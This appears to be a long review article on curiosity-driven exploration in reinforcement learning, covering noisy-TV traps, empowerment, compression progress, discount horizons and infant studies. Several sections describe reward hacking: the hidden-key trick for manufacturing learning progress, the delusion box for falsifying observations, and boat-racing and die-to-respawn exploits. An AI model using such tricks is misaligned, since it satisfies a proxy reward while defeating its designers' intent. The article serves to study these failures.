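| Device | Average surprise once the agent understands it | Empowerment |
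|---|---|---|
| Switch with two settings | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Dial with eight settings | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Dial that picks one of eight settings at random | 3 bits | 0 bits |

A surprise-seeking agent would choose the random dial, while an empowerment-seeking agent would choose the one that works. The remote control is a less extreme case because the agent can decide whether the picture changes. If it can either press a button that picks one of eight channels at random or stay on the current channel, its empowerment is about 0.72 bits. With a separate button for each channel, its empowerment would be 3 bits.

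Some developmental psychologists think empowerment could explain how children learn about causes. An agent with a more accurate causal model can control more of its world, and an agent that tries to gain control has to find out which actions have reliable effects. Children could do this by trying different actions and watching for consistent results, without comparing every possible causal model. The idea applies less easily to causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon's effect on the tides.

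In *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to artificial agents. They combine a world model that represents causal structure with a reward for empowerment, and expect each to improve the other.

Experiments in the 1970s suggested that even infants enjoy control. The psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to move it, and varied their movements as if to see what each one did. In similar experiments, infants kept acting even when they barely looked at the result. They smiled when their actions produced an effect, but not when the same effect happened regardless of what they did.

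A more recent study compared control with variety in older participants. Psychologists showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. Each machine had a big, a medium and a small slot. The first machine produced the same size of star whichever slot the original went into. The second produced a star that matched the size of the slot, and the third produced a star of random size. The psychologists then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked the participants for an extra-small star. Forty-six percent of the children and 81 percent of the adults chose the new slot on the second machine, while 20 percent of the children and 5 percent of the adults chose the random machine.

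In a follow-up with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine let participants control either the star's size or its brightness, while the other feature varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make bigger things, 73 percent of the children and 80 percent of the adults chose the one that controlled size. So most participants could ignore variation they couldn't control when their goal required it.

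In the first study, the psychologists also asked which machine participants would keep for work and which for play. To make new things at work, 49 percent of the children and 75 percent of the adults chose the machine that offered both control and variety. For play, 59 percent of the adults still chose it, but the children's choices were spread about evenly across all three machines. Some children may not have understood the difference or may have answered at random. But their choices are also consistent with children being able to recognise a random machine and avoid it when they need a particular result, while still enjoying playing with it.

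### Understanding noise without losing interest in it

Recognising noise doesn't give an agent a reason to avoid it. If the agent's reward is surprise, a coin toss gives it the same reward whether it understands how the coin works or knows only the odds. The agent could explain every toss perfectly in hindsight and still prefer the coin to an unexplored room.

The methods that resisted noise best also changed what the agent was rewarded for. Instead of surprise, Savinov and colleagues rewarded distance from what the agent remembers, and Jarrett and colleagues rewarded the prediction error that remains after accounting for chance. Inverse-dynamics features change the reward least, since the agent is still rewarded for surprise, but about fewer things. These features are the most vulnerable to noise the agent can trigger.

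This brings the causal view close to the view that agents should be rewarded for learning. The reward for hindsight error disappears when there is nothing left to learn, just as a reward for learning progress should. The causal model adds a way to identify which part of an outcome was random, so the agent doesn't need a separate estimate of how much noise to subtract.

A reward for control can also trap an agent. An agent rewarded for how much empowerment it has could stay beside a perfectly reliable remote control, earning 3 bits at every step without learning anything new. A reward for gaining empowerment would stop once the agent had mastered the buttons.

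A causal model alone helps more when the agent has a task. If the agent knows that changing the channel can't open a door or bring the exit closer, it can work out that pressing the button won't help it collect task reward, without first wasting time on the television in many mazes. It still has to expect some reward elsewhere before it will leave.

But the agent needs varied experience to learn the causal model in the first place. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the surprise-seeking agent settled early among the random cells. An agent that settles beside a television that early may learn very well how the remote control works, but it won't learn what the doors do.

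## The view that any measure of interest can be exploited

An agent rewarded for learning leaves a fair coin because there is nothing to learn from it. But a capable agent could keep building new things to learn from. On this view, an agent rewarded for learning instead of surprise can still get stuck in a curiosity trap. Learning is a proxy for the knowledge that the designer wants the agent to have. If the agent can easily produce things to learn that are of no use to anyone, it has no reason to look for anything else.

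### The hidden key

The main example concerns compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of everything it has observed. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) reports a thought experiment that Steve Rayhawk described to Looks. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a random key into a much longer sequence. Anyone with the key can reproduce the whole sequence, but to an agent with limited computing power and no key, it looks like coin flips.

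Suppose a 256-bit key produces a million bits, and the generator's own code takes up 5,000 bits. An agent that sees the sequence first has to store every bit of it. When the agent then reads the key, it can replace the sequence with the key and the generator. The table shows the reward, with the key now part of the history:

| | Sequence and key, old model | Sequence and key, new model | Reward |
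|---|---|---|---|
| First sequence | 1,000,256 bits | 5,256 bits | 995,000 bits |
| Each later sequence | 1,000,256 bits | 256 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

The agent gets slightly more reward for later sequences than for the first because it has already stored the generator. But when it keeps returning to a room that was unfamiliar at first, its reward falls with every visit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), publicly raised a similar objection at the Singularity Summit in October 2009, where Schmidhuber gave a talk on compression progress. Yudkowsky recalls in *AI Alignment*, MIRI's transcript of a later talk, that he told Schmidhuber the best way to maximise compression progress was to build a device that encrypts streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. This is almost the same trick as Rayhawk's, because a common form of encryption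 turns a run of 1s into a pseudorandom sequence with every bit flipped.

Yudkowsky says Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as the goal to give an advanced AI, whereas The New Atlantis (2009), reporting from the talk, describes it as a theory of how intelligence, art and humour work. The encryption example is a counterexample to a theory of human curiosity, since few people would enjoy decrypting runs of 1s all day, but if compression progress is an AI's goal, the example is a prediction of what the AI would do.

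The trick works because the reward counts savings but ignores the new data that make them possible. When the random-looking bits arrive, the agent's history grows by a million bits, and the agent loses no reward. If the designer subtracted that growth from the reward, each later sequence would lower the agent's total by 256 bits. But the total would then depend only on how short the agent's encoded history was at the end, and the agent could keep that history shortest by sitting in the dark. The designer also cannot simply forbid the agent to produce its own data, because the agent does that when it runs experiments too.

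The agent can repeat the trick forever if its model is a stored description of the past, because every new key shortens that description. But if the model is a procedure that has learned to look for keys, the old version can already use each new key, so there is no improvement to reward. The agent would then have to vary the trick, perhaps by changing the generator or disguising the key.

Information gain has a similar weakness if the agent has hypotheses about what is in its world as well as how the world works. An agent that thoroughly shuffles a pack of cards face down doesn't know their order. Turning them over yields log₂(52!), or about 226 bits, and the agent can then shuffle them again for the same reward. The designer could prevent this by rewarding only learning about rules, but then the agent would get no reward for finding out what is in an unopened drawer.

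### When the trick fails

Looks argues that the hidden key works only on some agents. Even without the key, an agent can write a short program that reproduces the sequence by storing roughly the first 256 bits and trying every possible key until one generates them. This program would take an extremely long time to run, so its value depends on how the agent counts computing time. The table applies his argument to the million-bit sequence, leaving out the generator's code.

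| How the agent counts computing time | Cost without the key | Cost with the key | Gain from the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is free | 256 bits | 256 bits | 0 |
| Each doubling of running time costs one bit | 520 bits | 276 bits | 244 bits |
| The program must finish in practice | 1,000,000 bits | 256 bits | About 1,000,000 bits |

The second row uses a measure that Schmidhuber suggested, in which saving one bit counts as much as halving the running time. Checking 2²⁵⁶ keys against 256 bits takes about 2²⁶⁴ steps, which adds 264 bits to the total. Generating a million bits from a known key takes about 2²⁰ steps, which adds 20 bits. For a much longer sequence, with 2ⁿ bits for a key of n bits, Looks found that the gain was at most logarithmic in n. Writing out such a sequence takes almost as long as searching for its key, so knowing the key saves little time.

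The third row describes any agent that could exist. Omohundro (2014), in *the whole universe cant search 500 bits*, cites physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 10⁵¹ operations per second. Even if it could check one key per operation, it would need more than 200 million times the age of the universe to try all 256-bit keys.

Looks concludes that the trick certainly fails if computing time is unlimited, but that compression progress is meant for agents too limited to search for the key. An agent that could immediately find the shortest description of its history would never make progress by thinking longer. The limits that let an agent make gradual progress therefore also make it vulnerable to the trick.

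An agent can also be too weak to exploit a key. The neural networks in the maze and video-game experiments would probably never have learned the generator's rule, even if they had been given the key. The argument applies to agents that can use a key but can't guess it.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber's rule for predicting progress wouldn't protect such an agent. The rule favours whatever has produced progress most recently, so it would always favour a device that reveals a new key every minute. They also analysed an agent that assumes its data came from fast programs and therefore expects almost no further progress from anything. This agent wouldn't wait for a key, but it would also give up on hard problems.

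### Weighting data by importance

Looks's remedy is to count compression progress only to the extent that the data matter:

weighted compression progress = Σ wᵢ × bits saved on data of kind i

The designer sets the weights wᵢ in advance. Pseudorandom sequences might get a weight of zero, while books and images of human faces get higher ones. Looks calls this less elegant than the original principle but perhaps more practical. He thinks it also describes people better, since they care about faces and relationships before they learn anything from them. He argues that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they come from bodily experience.

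This largely returns the problem to the designer, who must then specify what is important. If all unfamiliar data get a weight of zero, the agent has no reason to explore anything new, but with a weight of 0.001, the million-bit sequence still earns 1,000 bits.

The agent could also hide the sequence in something with a high weight. In a million-pixel photograph of a face, it could replace the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness with a bit from the generator. The picture would look the same, so it would still count as a face, and revealing the key would save about a million bits at full weight. To prevent this, the designer would have to weight individual details of the image, which requires knowing which details are worth learning.

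Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare judging data by their content to choosing the agent's prior assumptions. With experience, an agent can learn which kinds of data tend to reward further study. It could then decide for itself how much weight to give some of them, but a device that reveals keys would also have an excellent record of rewarding further study.

Another method, OMNI, uses a language model to judge what is interesting. The model has learned from human writing what people find worthwhile, so it would probably reject a stream of encrypted 1s. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice, but they doubt that it will work in fields people haven't explored. They add that an AI may learn nothing from something that would teach a person, and that language models have no special insight into what they could still learn.

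Imperfect weights may still be good enough for a weak agent, as long as the tricks it can find earn less reward than real exploration.

### Farming as reward hacking

Reward hacking is when an agent gets a high reward without doing what the designer intended. In 2016, an OpenAI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle through three targets for points instead of finishing the race. An agent that exploits its curiosity reward is also reward hacking, but it computes that reward itself. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a robot whose designers reward it for moving forward without hitting anything, hoping it will explore. It soon discovers that driving in circles earns the most reward.

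In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues defined a stand-in reward as unhackable if a policy that earns more of it never earns less of the true reward. They proved that if the agent can choose any policy, including random ones, only trivial stand-ins are unhackable, such as a reward that never varies. This supports the view that any measure of interest can be exploited, but it shows only that harmful policies exist. An agent may never find them, or may find them only after enough exploration.

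Yudkowsky argues that success in tests is weak evidence of what a more capable agent will do. A stronger agent searches a wider range of policies, so it may find one that the weaker agent and the designer both missed. If the designer adds a penalty for that policy, the agent may settle on a similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. For instance, if the designer bans pseudorandom generators, the agent might shuffle cards instead.

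The experiments with noisy televisions therefore can't settle whether a reward for learning can be exploited. They tested whether agents would move away from noise that experimenters had added or that a game already contained. None of the agents could build a machine that would produce learning progress. The hidden key remains a thought experiment, and how soon it becomes a practical problem depends on how capable curious agents become.

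### Falsifying observations

An agent could also earn reward by controlling what it sees. Ring and Orseau imagine a device, the delusion box, that sits between an agent and its environment. At each step, the agent acts in the environment and also gives the box a program that can replace the next observation with anything it likes. They ask which of four agents would use the box:

| Agent | What it is rewarded for | What it does with the box |
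|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward that arrives as part of each observation | Replaces the reward with the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached a goal | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting the next observation correctly | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Doesn't use it consistently |

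The reinforcement-learning agent starts using the box only once it is fairly sure that the box exists. If it would otherwise expect half the maximum reward, it starts by the time it is two-thirds sure. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to block out real observations, because any of them might prove it wrong. The knowledge-seeking agent gains little from using it, since it learns nothing about the environment behind the box from a sequence it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that knowledge-seeking may be the best basis for a general AI.

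Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent appears to be an exception to the view that every measure can be exploited, but this depends on strong assumptions. Their agents are versions of AIXI with unlimited computing power, and Ring and Orseau argue for their results informally instead of proving them. The knowledge-seeking agent has the same reward as Aslanides's Square agent, which got stuck at a source of noise. It avoids that trap because Ring and Orseau assume that every possible environment is a deterministic program.

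The argument also assumes that the agent can work out what its own program will display. An agent with limited computing power could have the box show it a sequence generated from a key it hadn't read yet, which would give it another way to manufacture progress.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the environment instead of its observations. An agent that wants a room to be clean then gains nothing by showing itself a picture of a clean room. The proposal requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. His proposal doesn't prevent the hidden-key trick, in which every observation is genuine.

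### Would a curious AI be safe?

In 2023, Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI and proposed making its AI safe by making it "maximally curious". He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because a universe with humans is much more interesting than one without them. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes him as saying that he would pause advanced AI development if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic.

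If curiosity means compression progress, Musk's argument works only if people remain a better source of progress than anything the AI could build. The hidden key gives a reason to doubt this, because a machine could reveal keys without people. An AI's interest in people could also fade as it learned to predict them. Schmidhuber deliberately set aside the possibility that curiosity is harmful and can "kill the cat".

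Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises an objection that would apply even if the AI never exploited its reward. He thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential for training a capable agent in a complex environment, but that it makes the agent's goals worse. The AI might satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people value, even if it finds people interesting. He imagines one that sees him in a burning house and hesitates to save him because it is curious about what people do when they are on fire.

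*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a different problem, which is that nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the desires they want. It cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to avoid well-substantiated claims that were politically incorrect. This illustrates how hard it is to control an AI but is weak evidence about curiosity, because xAI had changed Grok's instructions and did not reward it for learning.

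An AI can also seek information without being curious. The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes valuing truth for itself from valuing it because it helps achieve other goals. Byrnes would prefer an AI that values truth because it is useful. He points out that people will read an extremely boring book if they think it will help them do something they care about. He suggests that designers might be able to turn off the curiosity drive once the AI is intelligent enough to seek information because it helps achieve its goals.

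Another participant objected that an AI without curiosity might fail to notice important changes, such as a fire hose it had overlooked. Byrnes compared this to insisting that a chess program needs a built-in drive to protect its queen. A good program learns when the queen is worth protecting, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could likewise learn when it needs more information. But Norman and Clune's experiments suggest that an agent may struggle to learn this from task reward alone when exploring initially lowers its reward. Turning off curiosity too early could cause the same problem.

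## Whether a longer horizon weakens the trap or deepens it

A longer horizon makes an agent rewarded for surprise give more weight to all future surprises, including those from the trap. Whether this helps the agent leave depends on how much surprise it can find elsewhere and how long that surprise lasts.

### A box and a house

Suppose a box beside the agent flips a fair coin at every step, which yields 1 bit of surprise per step forever. A house lies ten steps away, along a path that the agent's model already predicts perfectly. The house yields 4 bits per step for ten steps, after which the model has learned everything in it. The agent can then walk the ten steps back to the box.

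If the agent makes the trip, it gets nothing for ten steps, 4 bits per step for the next ten, nothing on the way back, and 1 bit per step from then on:

value of staying = 1/(1−γ)

value of the trip = [4(γ¹⁰ − γ²⁰) + γ³⁰]/(1−γ)

| γ | Horizon | Staying at the box | Trip, then the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 108.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 1,009.9 |

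The trip becomes the better choice when γ rises above about 0.908, which is a horizon of 11 steps. In this case, a longer horizon weakens the trap, because the agent leaves the box and learns what is in the house. But the house yields 40 bits in total, and the agent gives up 30 bits from the box to get them, so the trip is never more than 10 bits better than staying. Once the agent knows the house, it goes back to the box for good. More houses would keep it away for longer, but it would return once it had explored them all, so a long horizon can postpone farming but not prevent it.

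If the house yields only 2 bits per step, the agent gains 20 bits from the trip but gives up 30, so the trip isn't worthwhile at any horizon. The house must yield more than 4.2 bits per step to attract an agent with γ = 0.9. A longer horizon lowers this threshold, but never below 3 bits per step. The agent therefore leaves a new but only mildly surprising place unexplored, however far ahead it looks.

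A longer horizon can also lead the agent to a stronger trap. If the house is replaced with a second box that yields 2 bits per step forever, walking to that box is worth 7.0 at γ = 0.9, so the agent stays where it is. At γ = 0.99, the walk is worth 180.9, so the agent moves to the second box and collects its reward instead.

A longer horizon can deepen the trap further when the agent also has a task. Suppose an exit twenty steps away gives a task reward of 100 and ends the episode, and each bit of surprise counts as a reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, leaving is worth 13.5 and staying at the first box is worth 10, so the agent leaves. At γ = 0.99, leaving is worth 82.6 and staying is worth 100, so it stays. The one-time task reward can never be worth more than 100, but the value of an endless series of small rewards grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

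One solution is to use a separate discount factor for each kind of reward. With γ = 0.99 for task reward and γ = 0.9 for surprise, leaving the trap is worth 82.6 and staying forever is worth 10.

### The same choice with information gain

Now suppose the reward is information gain and the agent knows that the coin in the box is fair. The box is then worth nothing at any horizon. If the agent can learn everything surprising in the house, the house still yields 4 bits per step, and the trip is worth 9.1 at γ = 0.9 and 34.6 at γ = 0.99.

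However, an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to start walking. The first step along the path teaches it nothing, and neither does another flip of the coin, so both actions are worth zero. At γ = 0.5, the trip is worth 0.008 bits, a difference that a learning agent could easily miss because its value estimates contain larger errors. Even though information gain removes the reason to stay at the box, the agent needs a long enough horizon to have a reason to go anywhere else.

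The table adds task reward, for which a short horizon doesn't justify much exploration, as Guez and colleagues note.

| Reward | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Stays at the box | Visits places that are surprising enough, then returns to the box |
| Information gain | Has no reason to stay, but none to start walking | Walks to the house and has no reason to return |
| Task reward | Explores little | Explores where it expects to find something useful for the task |

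Even with task reward, the longest horizon isn't always best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* compared ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1 in a simulated foraging task. The agent did best with a horizon of about 16 steps when rewards were close together and about 32 steps when they were more spread out.

### A machine with an alarm

In the box-and-house example, a long enough horizon at least sends the agent to the house once. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a case in which no discount factor makes a surprise-seeking agent explore. Their agent faces a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. It begins by choosing between two permanent modes:

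- Inspection tells the agent at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then turns off the machine's display.
- Play leaves the display on. Each time the agent presses a button, the display shows a digit that depends on the button and a colour chosen at random. The agent already knows how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it.

The agent can observe the alarm in both modes. Inspection is the better way to explore because an agent that has inspected the machine could simulate the display for itself. An agent that chose play may never learn whether the alarm will ring, since no finite period of silence proves that it won't.

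An agent rewarded for surprise always chooses play. The first observation yields 2 bits of surprise in either mode. After that, the random colour in play mode yields another bit every second step, while the blank display yields none. The alarm is also less surprising on average to an agent that knows whether it will ring. Play is therefore never behind, so changing the weight on later rewards can't put the other mode ahead. Viteri and colleagues prove this for every γ between 0 and 1, for both the Shannon reward that Aslanides tested and the related Square reward. An agent rewarded for empowerment also chooses play at every γ, because it can control the digit.

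The same researchers prove a more favourable result for information gain. If the agent considers a finite number of possible worlds and gives each one some probability, a policy that explores strictly better by their standard always has a higher total information gain, without discounting.

The alarm falls outside this guarantee because it could ring at infinitely many different times. With the chosen probabilities, both modes eventually provide the same 2 bits of information on average, so an agent that doesn't discount is indifferent between them. An agent that does discount prefers inspection, which provides the information sooner. So removing the discount entirely can make an agent's choice worse, even when the reward is information gain.

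### Planning to learn

An agent that wants to learn as much as possible over a long period has to consider what each action will let it learn later. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, define the value of an action for such an agent as:

value = expected information gain now + γ × expected value of the situation that follows

This has the same form as the value of an action for task reward, but information gains are harder to add up. If a coin lands heads and then tails, each flip may change the agent's beliefs and so produce a gain, but the second may undo most of the first change, leaving the beliefs almost where they started. Sun and colleagues show that gains do add up on average, before the agent knows the outcomes, so it can use the sum for planning.

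They interpret γ as the probability that the agent can continue after each step. An agent with γ = 0.9 acts as if, at every step, it had a 10 percent chance of being forced to leave its environment. Some discounting is necessary if the agent could go on forever, because flipping even a single coin of unknown bias would then yield an unlimited total of information.

Exact planning quickly becomes impossible. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, a plan for the next twenty steps has to cover about a trillion sequences (4²⁰). Sun and colleagues therefore use an approximation. At each step, the agent plans as if its current estimates were correct and wouldn't change during the plan. It then takes one action, updates its estimates and plans again. They prove that the approximation's error shrinks as the agent gains experience of every action in every place.

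They tested it in a world of 60 places, with a group of five at each end and a corridor of 50 between them. The agent could move predictably along the corridor, but its moves within each group had random results, with probabilities it had to learn. They compared four agents over 4,000 steps:

| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Random | Had difficulty getting through the corridor |
| Q-learning, rewarded for information gain | Stayed in the first group |
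| Greedy, choosing the largest expected gain from the next step | Moved back and forth between the groups |
| Planning, using the approximation | Moved back and forth between the groups and learned most, especially early on |

Q-learning is a standard method for learning the value of each action from past rewards. The Q-learning agent got stuck because it soon had almost nothing left to learn from the first few steps into the corridor. The value of those steps fell below that of staying in the group, and the agent had no experience of the other end. A long horizon does little for such an agent if it can't estimate how much it would learn somewhere it hasn't been.

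The greedy agent did better than the box-and-house example suggests, probably because the corridor was new to it and each step taught it something. On a path it already knew perfectly, it would have had no reason to keep going. Sun and colleagues show only a typical run, so it is hard to judge how much planning helps.

### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues put separate horizons into practice in their 2018 work on random network distillation. The method rewards novelty in three steps:

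1. A target network with random weights, which never change, converts an observation into a list of numbers.
2. A predictor network learns to produce the same numbers from the same observation. It trains on observations the agent has already made.
3. The agent receives the squared difference between the two lists as its intrinsic reward.

The predictor is usually wrong about observations unlike any it has trained on. To check this, the researchers trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had seen, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

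The predictor never has to guess what will happen next. If a coin has only two faces, the predictor can learn the right numbers for each one, and further flips bring no reward even though their order is random. But a screen that keeps showing new pictures is a source of novelty as well as noise, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues later trapped agents of this kind with random photographs. OpenAI's blog post *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* therefore goes too far in claiming that the method is immune to the noisy-television problem.

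The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms. As in Jarrett and colleagues' test, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action, here with a 25 percent chance at each step. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether its next step would take it across. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent without curiosity and 8,152 for one with random network distillation.

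The trapped agent also received task reward, and used γ = 0.999 for it and γ = 0.99 for surprise. Its horizon was about 1,000 steps for task reward and 100 for surprise, but it still got stuck. This supports the earlier point that a long task horizon can't draw an agent towards rewards that its value function hasn't learned to expect.

To use two discount factors, the agent learns one value function for task reward and another for intrinsic reward, and adds their estimates. Burda and colleagues then varied the two factors in agents with random network distillation:

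| γ for task reward | γ for intrinsic reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Starting point |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | Much better performance |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | Worse than with 0.99 for intrinsic reward |
| No task reward | 0.99 | Found more than half of the rooms |
| No task reward | 0.999 | Found more rooms than with 0.99, up to 21 in one run |

A longer horizon for task reward clearly helped in this test, while a longer horizon for novelty helped only when the agent had no task. But the evidence is weak. Burda and colleagues also write that the higher discount factor for novelty made no significant difference without task reward. The comparisons with task reward used five runs each and an earlier version of the code. When they repeated the best setting with ten new runs, performance was very different. They explain that results in this game depend heavily on a few choices, such as whether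 the agent goes left or right from the first room.

They don't explain why a longer horizon for novelty would hurt. Perhaps the reward doesn't last. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a drawback of the method, because the predictor eventually learns to match the target network even in places the agent has rarely visited. An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead may therefore be counting on novelty that will be gone when it arrives.

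*Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) builds the horizon into the intrinsic reward. Its agent predicts a discounted sum of random features over many future steps, so the reward depends on later observations. With a discount factor of 0 for these predictions, the method becomes random network distillation.

### Horizons that continue after death

Burda and colleagues let the intrinsic return continue after "game over", as in the earlier tests of curiosity without task reward. In their example, a player might never attempt a difficult jump towards a possible secret room if dying ended her chance of future discoveries.

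Without task reward, agents found more rooms when the return continued past the end of each episode. With task reward, they still found more rooms, but the difference was smaller and the average score was about the same either way.

The researchers ended the task return at death, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and collect it again. OpenAI reports that a bug once let the task return continue past death. The team noticed only because the value estimates for task reward rose and fell in a regular pattern.

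### Playing with danger

Even the agents that performed well often kept playing with dangerous objects once they had collected all the task reward they knew how to get reliably. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations keep seeming new because they are hard to reach and survive, and so remain rare in the agent's experience.

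This resembles the return to the box after the house. The agent pursues task reward as long as it expects more, then goes to the best source of intrinsic reward it knows. It isn't clear that the agent would play with the skull forever, since each jump also trains the predictor, which should reduce the intrinsic reward.

The agents also failed at exploration that required giving up a reward first. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The final room is behind two locked doors, so the agent must save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed, although opening them would give it an immediate reward. The bonus for novelty was too small to make up for that loss. In one long experiment, only one of ten runs found all 24 rooms and completed the level. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method can explore the consequences of short-term decisions, but not plans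 that require coordinating choices over a long time.

### When the agent keeps changing its mind

All these agents use a fixed discount factor, which is known as exponential discounting. Looks points to evidence that people and many animals discount hyperbolically instead. A reward r that is t steps away is then worth about:

r/(1 + t)

Suppose an agent can have 1 bit now or 3 bits four steps later. The single bit is worth 1 and the three bits are worth 3/5 = 0.6, so the agent takes the single bit. Ten steps earlier, it would have preferred to wait, because the single bit was worth 1/11 = 0.09 and the three bits were worth 3/15 = 0.2. The agent's preference reverses as the smaller reward gets close.

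With exponential discounting, this kind of reversal can't happen. At γ = 0.9, three bits four steps later are worth about twice as much as one bit now, and the ratio stays the same however far away both rewards are. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a planning agent that could take a small reward at every step or wait for larger ones. It took the small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less and waited when γ was 0.6 or more, which raised its total reward from 792 to 33,000. The researchers detected no such reversals at any discount factor they tried.

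Hyperbolic discounting gives very distant rewards more weight than exponential discounting does, but it can still keep an agent at the box. If the agent leaves now for the house that yields 4 bits per step, the house is worth 2.68 and the 30 steps it misses at the box are worth 3.99, so it stays. If it plans to leave in ten steps, the house is worth 1.59 and the missed steps are worth 1.35, so it prefers to leave then. But when those ten steps have passed, it faces the first choice again, so it keeps putting off leaving.

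Looks applies the same idea to art. A person could get the most compression progress from a complex painting by studying its parts in a particular order, but someone who discounts hyperbolically will choose whatever gives progress soonest. He suggests that people prefer experiences that limit how fast they can use up the pleasure, even if a perfectly patient person could get more from something else.

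Using different discount factors for task reward and surprise can cause a similar problem. In the earlier example with the exit, one more step at the box earns 1 and reduces the value of the exit by only about 0.8. The agent's best plan is to stay for two or three steps and then leave. But after those steps it faces the same choice, so if it replans each time, it may never leave. An agent that learns the value of its actual behavior would find that staying forever is worth only 10, which gives it a reason to leave.

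## What animals and people do with repeated surprises

Someone who checks the mailbox every day wants a letter, and a cat that crouches beside a mouse hole for an hour wants a meal. Both look a little like an agent in a curiosity trap because they keep doing something that usually brings them nothing, but the agent stays for the surprise itself.

### The mailbox and the mouse hole

Suppose a letter comes on half of all days. One check after the delivery gives 1 bit of surprise, as much as a coin flip, and further checks that day give none. Someone who knows the delivery time therefore has no reason to check twice.

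Now suppose the mail could come in any of eight hours, each equally likely. Someone who checks every hour gets 2.5 bits of surprise per day on average, because she also finds out when the letter came. An agent rewarded for surprise would prefer these eight checks to one. But if a letter gives her a reward of 10 and each walk to the mailbox a reward of −1, a single check at the end of the day gives her 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 on average, and every earlier check lowers that by 1 without bringing more letters. If the box only held advertisements, the daily check would still give her 1 bit of surprise, but she would have no reason to go.

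Surprise is an even worse explanation for the cat's behavior. Suppose the cat must wait 50 steps beside the hole and then catches a mouse one time in five. The outcome yields 0.72 bits of surprise on average, or about 0.014 bits per step, so a cat that wanted surprise would get much more of it by watching leaves blow about.

The wait makes sense if the cat values the meal and looks far enough ahead. If a mouse is worth 100, the wait is worth about 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and about 12 at γ = 0.99. A cat with the shorter horizon would pounce on a passing beetle worth 1, even if this scared the mouse away.

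Both also need some idea of what causes the payoff. A cat that didn't connect mice with holes might wait beside a blank wall. The person knows that a mail carrier brings the letters, so she can stop checking as soon as the carriers go on strike. Someone who knew only that half of all checks bring a letter would take longer to notice that the letters had stopped, since five empty days in a row happen by chance about 3 percent of the time.

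The two examples fit both the view that long-term task reward keeps an agent out of traps and the view that an agent needs a causal model to avoid them. They don't show that real animals and people behave this way when a surprise has no payoff.

### Interest that follows learning

Some experiments suggest that people are most curious when they can expect to learn something. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, describe a study by Kang and colleagues, who asked people trivia questions and measured how confident they were of the answers. Curiosity was lowest when people had no clue or were very sure, and highest when they had some idea but weren't confident. Some were willing to pay for an answer they could have had for free after the session.

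A simple reward for surprise doesn't predict this, because the correct answer is most surprising to someone with no clue. That person also gains the most information, so a simple reward for information gain doesn't predict it either. Perhaps people expect to remember an answer better if they already know something about the subject. Or perhaps they want to find out whether their guess is right, which is most uncertain when they are about half sure. Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo note in *Quantifying Curiosity* that earlier research had typically failed to separate surprise from expected information gain as causes of curiosity.

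More direct evidence comes from studies that tracked learning over time. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews one in which infants looked longer at sequences of images when they were learning more quickly to predict where the next image would appear. In another, adults choosing among online games divided their time in a way that maximised their learning progress.

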